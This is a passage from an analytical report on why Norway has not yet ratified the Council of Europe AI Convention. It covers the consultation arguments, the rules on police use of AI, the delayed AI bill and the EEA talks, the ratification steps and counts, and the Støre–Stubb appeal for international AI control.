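
The scholars are right to object to the Ministry's reasoning. The AI Act does not give everyone the information that Article 14 requires, so the Ministry needed to show that other Norwegian law provides the rest, particularly in the private sector. The scholars' request that the Ministry go back and examine the sector legislation seems right.

The scholars have a weaker case that Norwegian law falls short for the patient they describe. She can complain, and she has a general right to information that a court or county governor could interpret to include AI. The scholars acknowledge that existing law may cover this, but object that the resulting rights are unclear and hard to predict.

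That objection has some force because a patient who does not know that AI was involved will not think to ask about it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), in a passage the scholars quote, calls for information that gives people "an effective ability" to exercise their rights. It also says that transparency should include telling people the level of automation behind consequential decisions. So there is probably a small gap in the duty to tell patients that AI took part. Norway might be able to close it with a regulation or clear guidance to hospitals and clinics, since the Convention leaves the choice of measures to the state.

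Other private uses look harder for the Ministry to fit under existing law, such as a property company using AI to rank applicants for its flats. Annex III does not list tenant screening, and a rejected applicant has no right to information comparable to the patient's. Discrimination law protects her, but she may never learn enough to suspect discrimination. If Norway accepted that such a system could significantly affect human rights, it would probably need a new rule or some other arrangement.

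Norway may have limited freedom to write its own AI rules. The AI Act aims at full harmonisation, and the Ministry thought it allowed few national adaptations. The scholars believe states can still restrict AI in particular sectors and give affected people further rights. They cite Italy as having used this freedom to clarify rules the EU has not fully harmonised.

### The police

The bill may not bring all of the AI Act's rules on policing into Norwegian law. The Ministry took the view that justice and home affairs are outside EEA cooperation. On its reading, several provisions therefore fall outside the EEA Agreement insofar as they concern law enforcement:

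- the ban on predicting from a person's profile that they will commit a crime
- the ban on using biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics
- the restrictions on live facial recognition in public places
- the conditions for identifying people from recordings afterwards

The Oslo scholars thought the Ministry had asserted this without enough support. They agreed that rules on the police fall outside the agreement, but warned that "law enforcement" has unclear limits and that some administrative agencies probably think they do it.

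The Ministry argued that the police could not lawfully use the prohibited systems anyway. The Norwegian constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights require a clear legal basis for intrusive surveillance, and Norway's police and criminal procedure laws provide none for predictive profiling or live facial recognition. However, the Ministry considered that biometric sorting of lawfully obtained material needs no separate legal basis and that existing rules on police data regulate it well enough.

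The scholars largely agreed about the level of protection but suggested writing the bans into Norwegian law. There is good reason to do so. If a practice is prohibited only because it has no legal basis, the Storting can end the prohibition by providing one.

The Ministry found that the Convention does not require Norway to legislate on police AI in the same form and detail as the AI Act. This is hard to dispute, because the treaty's articles are so general. The finding is also compatible with NIM's view that the Convention and the European Convention on Human Rights may still limit what the police can do, since the Convention's general duties cover ordinary police work.

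On 21 November 2025, the Justice Ministry opened a separate consultation on identifying people from recordings. It proposed to let the police use AI for this if prosecutors approved beforehand, and took the AI Act's level of protection as its starting point. KK-utvalget (2026), the committee that oversees police wiretapping, welcomed the regulation but preferred approval by a court, as Finland had proposed. It also wanted to limit the power to facial images, whereas the ministry had left the type of biometric data open to allow for new technology.

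The Ombud and Forbrukerrådet wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification, including commercial use. Both pointed to Article 5 of the AI Act, which allows states to adopt stricter rules.

### Who supported ratification

NIM and the Ombud both supported ratification, and Juristforbundet wanted it as soon as possible. Juristforbundet saw the Convention as a framework of values that could supplement the detailed EU rules, and thought joining would signal that Norway wanted to lead on trustworthy AI.

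These endorsements are brief, and none of the three bodies tested the Ministry's claim that the bill would be enough. If anything, the Ombud's criticism of the AI Act counts against that claim. The Oslo scholars examined the claim and rejected it, but they did not oppose joining the Convention. They asked for more legislation to accompany ratification.

None of these respondents opposed ratification, and neither did the Defence Ministry (Forsvarsdepartementet), whose response does not mention the Convention. This is unsurprising, since the treaty excludes national defence altogether. The ministry's *Svar på høring av forslag til ny lov om kunstig intelligens (KI-loven)* (2025) is about the AI Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The defence estates agency, for example, asked whether the exemption covers public events at historic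 fortresses.

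## Why ratification is still pending, late 2025 to December 2026

On 23 October 2026, more than a year after the consultation closed, Norway had still not ratified the Convention. The most likely reason is that the AI bill is late. The Ministry argued in 2025 that the bill would be enough to fulfil the Convention, and the bill now depends on amended EU rules and on talks about the EEA Agreement. Ministers' reported remarks on the bill do not explain the delay in ratification, so this explanation is inferred from the timetable and the Ministry's earlier reasoning.

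### The steps Norway has to take

Section 26 of the Norwegian Constitution gives the King, which in practice means the government, the power to enter into treaties. The Storting must consent before a treaty can bind Norway if the treaty concerns a matter of special importance, or if carrying it out requires a new law or another decision by the Storting.

By the Ministry's reasoning, the Convention probably requires a new law, because the AI bill is meant to fill gaps in existing law. If the bill were already in force when the government moved to ratify, that reason for needing the Storting's consent might no longer apply. A human rights treaty on AI could still count as specially important, though, and a government in doubt would lose little by asking for consent.

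Ratification with the Storting's consent involves four steps:

1. The government submits a proposal asking the Storting to consent.
2. A committee of the Storting reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, and the full Storting votes.
3. The King in Council, meaning the government in formal session with the King, ratifies the treaty.
4. Norway deposits its instrument of ratification, the document that records its consent, with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

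A bill needs two votes in the Storting, at least three days apart, and then royal assent. The 2025 consultation came before the first vote. The government can put a bill and a request for consent to a treaty in the same proposal.

Legislation is a separate matter because treaties do not automatically become Norwegian law. The Storting can give a treaty's text the force of law, as it did with the European Convention on Human Rights in the Human Rights Act of 1999. It can also write the treaty's requirements into ordinary statutes, or the government can conclude that existing law already meets them. The Ministry plans to combine the last two methods for the Convention. The AI bill would not make the Convention Norwegian law, so nobody could rely on it in court as they would on a statute, though Norwegian courts try to interpret national law consistently with the country's treaty obligations.

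### Why the AI bill is late

The government had planned for the act to take effect in late summer 2026. On 2 August Karianne Tung, then the minister, told the news agency NTB, in a story published by the newspaper Dagsavisen, that the government would hold a consultation in the autumn on the EU's amendments to the AI Act and hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. She added that progress depended partly on negotiations with the EU over bringing the AI Act into the EEA Agreement.

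The EU had changed the Act while Norway was preparing to adopt it. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of simplifications and postponements, was approved on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Portuguese law firm VdA lists the main new dates:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for high-risk systems built into products, or serving as their safety components, will apply from 2 August 2028.
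- EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision.

The draft that the Ministry published in June 2025 therefore referred to a version of the Act that is now out of date. The amending regulation (EU, 2026) is marked as relevant to the EEA, so Norway has reason to adopt the changes along with the original Act.

*Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the promised consultation opened on 30 October 2026. According to Teige, the consultation paper attributes the EU's postponement to slow work on technical standards, guidance and national supervision. By the time the consultation opened, Torgeir Micaelsen had succeeded Tung as minister of digitalisation and public governance. *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* (Haraldsen, 2026) was already discussing him as Tung's successor in mid-September. Micaelsen says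 the amendments will help businesses develop and use AI safely, with simpler requirements and more opportunities to test products. In his reported comments, he does not say when Norway will ratify the Convention.

He has also taken on a new national AI strategy, which the government will publish in the first half of 2027 to replace the one from 2020, according to Jørgenrud (2026), in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*. If both timetables hold, the strategy and the bill will arrive at about the same time. That would be a convenient moment to propose ratification, but there is no sign yet that the government plans to do so.

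### The talks on the EEA Agreement

Although Norway belongs to the internal market, an EU regulation applies there only after the EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU meets Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, decides to add it to the EEA Agreement. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces a note by the Ministry, last updated in December 2024, that describes what this would involve.

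The Ministry wrote that Norway would accept the decision only subject to the Storting's approval, because the Act requires changes in Norwegian law and has consequences for budgets and public administration. Norway cannot rewrite the regulation, but the Joint Committee can attach adaptation texts that adjust how it applies in the EEA countries. The Ministry expected to need them for at least three subjects:

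- supervision of high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control and justice, since that field lies outside the EEA Agreement
- the EU's powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both
- the European Commission's exclusive power, exercised through its AI Office, to supervise general-purpose models

The second and third are sensitive because they would give EU bodies authority over companies in a country outside the EU. In other fields, the EEA countries have often solved this by having their own supervisory body, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, make the formal decisions. It is unclear whether the negotiators will do the same here.

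The Ministry wrote in the same note that Norway would prioritise adopting the Act quickly to avoid different rules from the EU. This has not happened. In June 2026 the Storting's EU news service still considered the date for adding the Act to the EEA Agreement unclear, according to Dagsavisen. Europalov's list of events up to 16 November 2026 shows no Joint Committee decision, but it omits some other steps, including the June 2025 consultation.

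The bill need not wait for the Joint Committee's decision. For the GDPR in 2018, the government combined the new data protection act and the request for consent to the EEA decision in one proposal, and the Storting passed the act before the Joint Committee had decided. But the government had to know roughly what the adaptations would be, and those being negotiated for the AI Act involve difficult questions about who supervises whom.

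The delay matters for the Convention because the Ministry relied on Article 50 of the AI Act to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty has applied in the EU since 2 August 2026 but not in Norway, though Norwegian companies must follow it if their systems are for use in the EU. Tung said that the delay did not leave AI unregulated, since data protection, criminal and copyright law still apply. That is correct, but according to the Ministry, existing law does not always ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI system.

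### Could Norway ratify before it passes the bill?

The government is known only to have asked for views on ratifying in 2025 and to have claimed that the AI bill would suffice. NIM described the request as a proposal to ratify, while the legal scholars at Universitetet i Oslo wrote only that the Ministry had asked for opinions. Neither description includes a date or a condition that the bill must come first. Tung's August 2026 timetable, as quoted, is for the bill, not the treaty.

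The Ministry's reasoning does imply a preference for passing the bill first. If the bill fills gaps in Norwegian law, ratifying without it would leave Norway in breach wherever those gaps remained once the treaty was in force for Norway. States generally try to avoid this by changing their law before they ratify.

However, the reasoning does not show that Norway has to wait. The Convention is not yet in force, so the duties in its main chapters would not apply immediately if Norway ratified early. The treaty also lets states use measures other than legislation. Norway could issue guidance on telling people when they are dealing with AI, a duty that is worded quite softly in Article 15. A right to complain to a competent authority would be harder to provide by guidance, particularly against private companies. Norway's declaration on private actors does not mention the AI Act, so it is no obstacle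 to early ratification.

Norway could also begin work in some areas the treaty covers without the bill. The government has set up KI Norge, a national body that advises businesses and public agencies on AI, and is creating a sandbox within it. The sandbox fits Article 13 of the Convention, which covers supervised testing.

The main risk in ratifying first is that Norway would not control when its obligations began. Other states' ratifications could bring the treaty into force while the bill was still held up by the EEA talks. This risk looks small at present, because the treaty needs several more ratifications to enter into force.

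Norway could probably ratify first, but the government has little reason to do so if it expects to present the bill in spring 2027. If the EEA talks continue well beyond that, the case for ratifying first becomes stronger. If the Oslo scholars are right that the AI Act covers less than the Convention, passing the bill will not complete the legal work.

### How many ratifications the treaty needs

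Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the last ratification needed came on 10 June 2027, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 October.

So far only the EU has ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, which CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* covers. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Dutch register's entry for the Council of Europe treaty gives the position on 23 October 2026, and a Norwegian ratification would change the count as follows:

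| | All ratifications | By Council of Europe member states |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 5 | At least 3 |
| On 23 October 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| With Norway added | 2 | 1 |
| Still missing after Norway | 3 | At least 2 |

Norway's ratification would therefore not bring the treaty into force, but it would be the first by a member state. The requirement for three member states to ratify is the harder one to meet. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, but even if all five ratified, bringing the total to six, the treaty would not enter into force because none of them is a member state.

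Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe member states, and none of them belongs to the EU, which signed as a bloc. Unless EU countries join separately, the three ratifications required from member states must come from a group including Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and several smaller or newer signatories, such as Albania, which signed on 15 June 2026. CADE writes that individual member states are now parties alongside the EU, but the register shows no ratification by any state.

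An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article published by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, contains a more serious error. It states that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and names the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified. Norway, the United Kingdom and Moldova have only signed, and France has not signed separately.

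The date of 1 November 2025 does not fit either, because entry into force then would have required the decisive ratification in July. The Dutch register's log of changes to the Council of Europe treaty lists none between Ukraine's signature in May 2025 and Uruguay's in September, and the first ratification it lists is the EU's in May 2026. The original part of Werner's article, from September 2024, states the rule on ratifications correctly.

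### The appeal by Støre and Stubb

While the Convention remained unratified, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a separate appeal for international control of AI on 21 September 2026, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), they had agreed on it a week earlier at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland.

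Støre described two demands. Companies should have internal controls and inspections, and be able to stop potentially dangerous development and warn others about it. Governments should cooperate on common standards, openness and sharing reports of serious safety incidents. The early signatories included the leaders of several EU countries, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

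Digi.no's report, including its quotes from Støre and Stubb, does not mention the Convention, though the text of the appeal may. Støre drew a comparison with nuclear technology, where states agreed on a non-proliferation treaty and have an international agency to inspect and control. He left open whether the work should continue in the UN or regionally, and said the G7 was developing ideas under French leadership.

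Norway has called for new international rules while leaving an existing treaty unratified. Criticism of this is only partly fair, because the Convention would not do what Støre asked for. It has no inspectors and no system for reporting safety incidents between countries, and it excludes national defence. But Norway can join it without waiting for agreement between the United States and China, which Støre admitted his own initiative largely depends on.

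*Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the government met experts and organisations in October to gather ideas for the new AI strategy and for following up the appeal.
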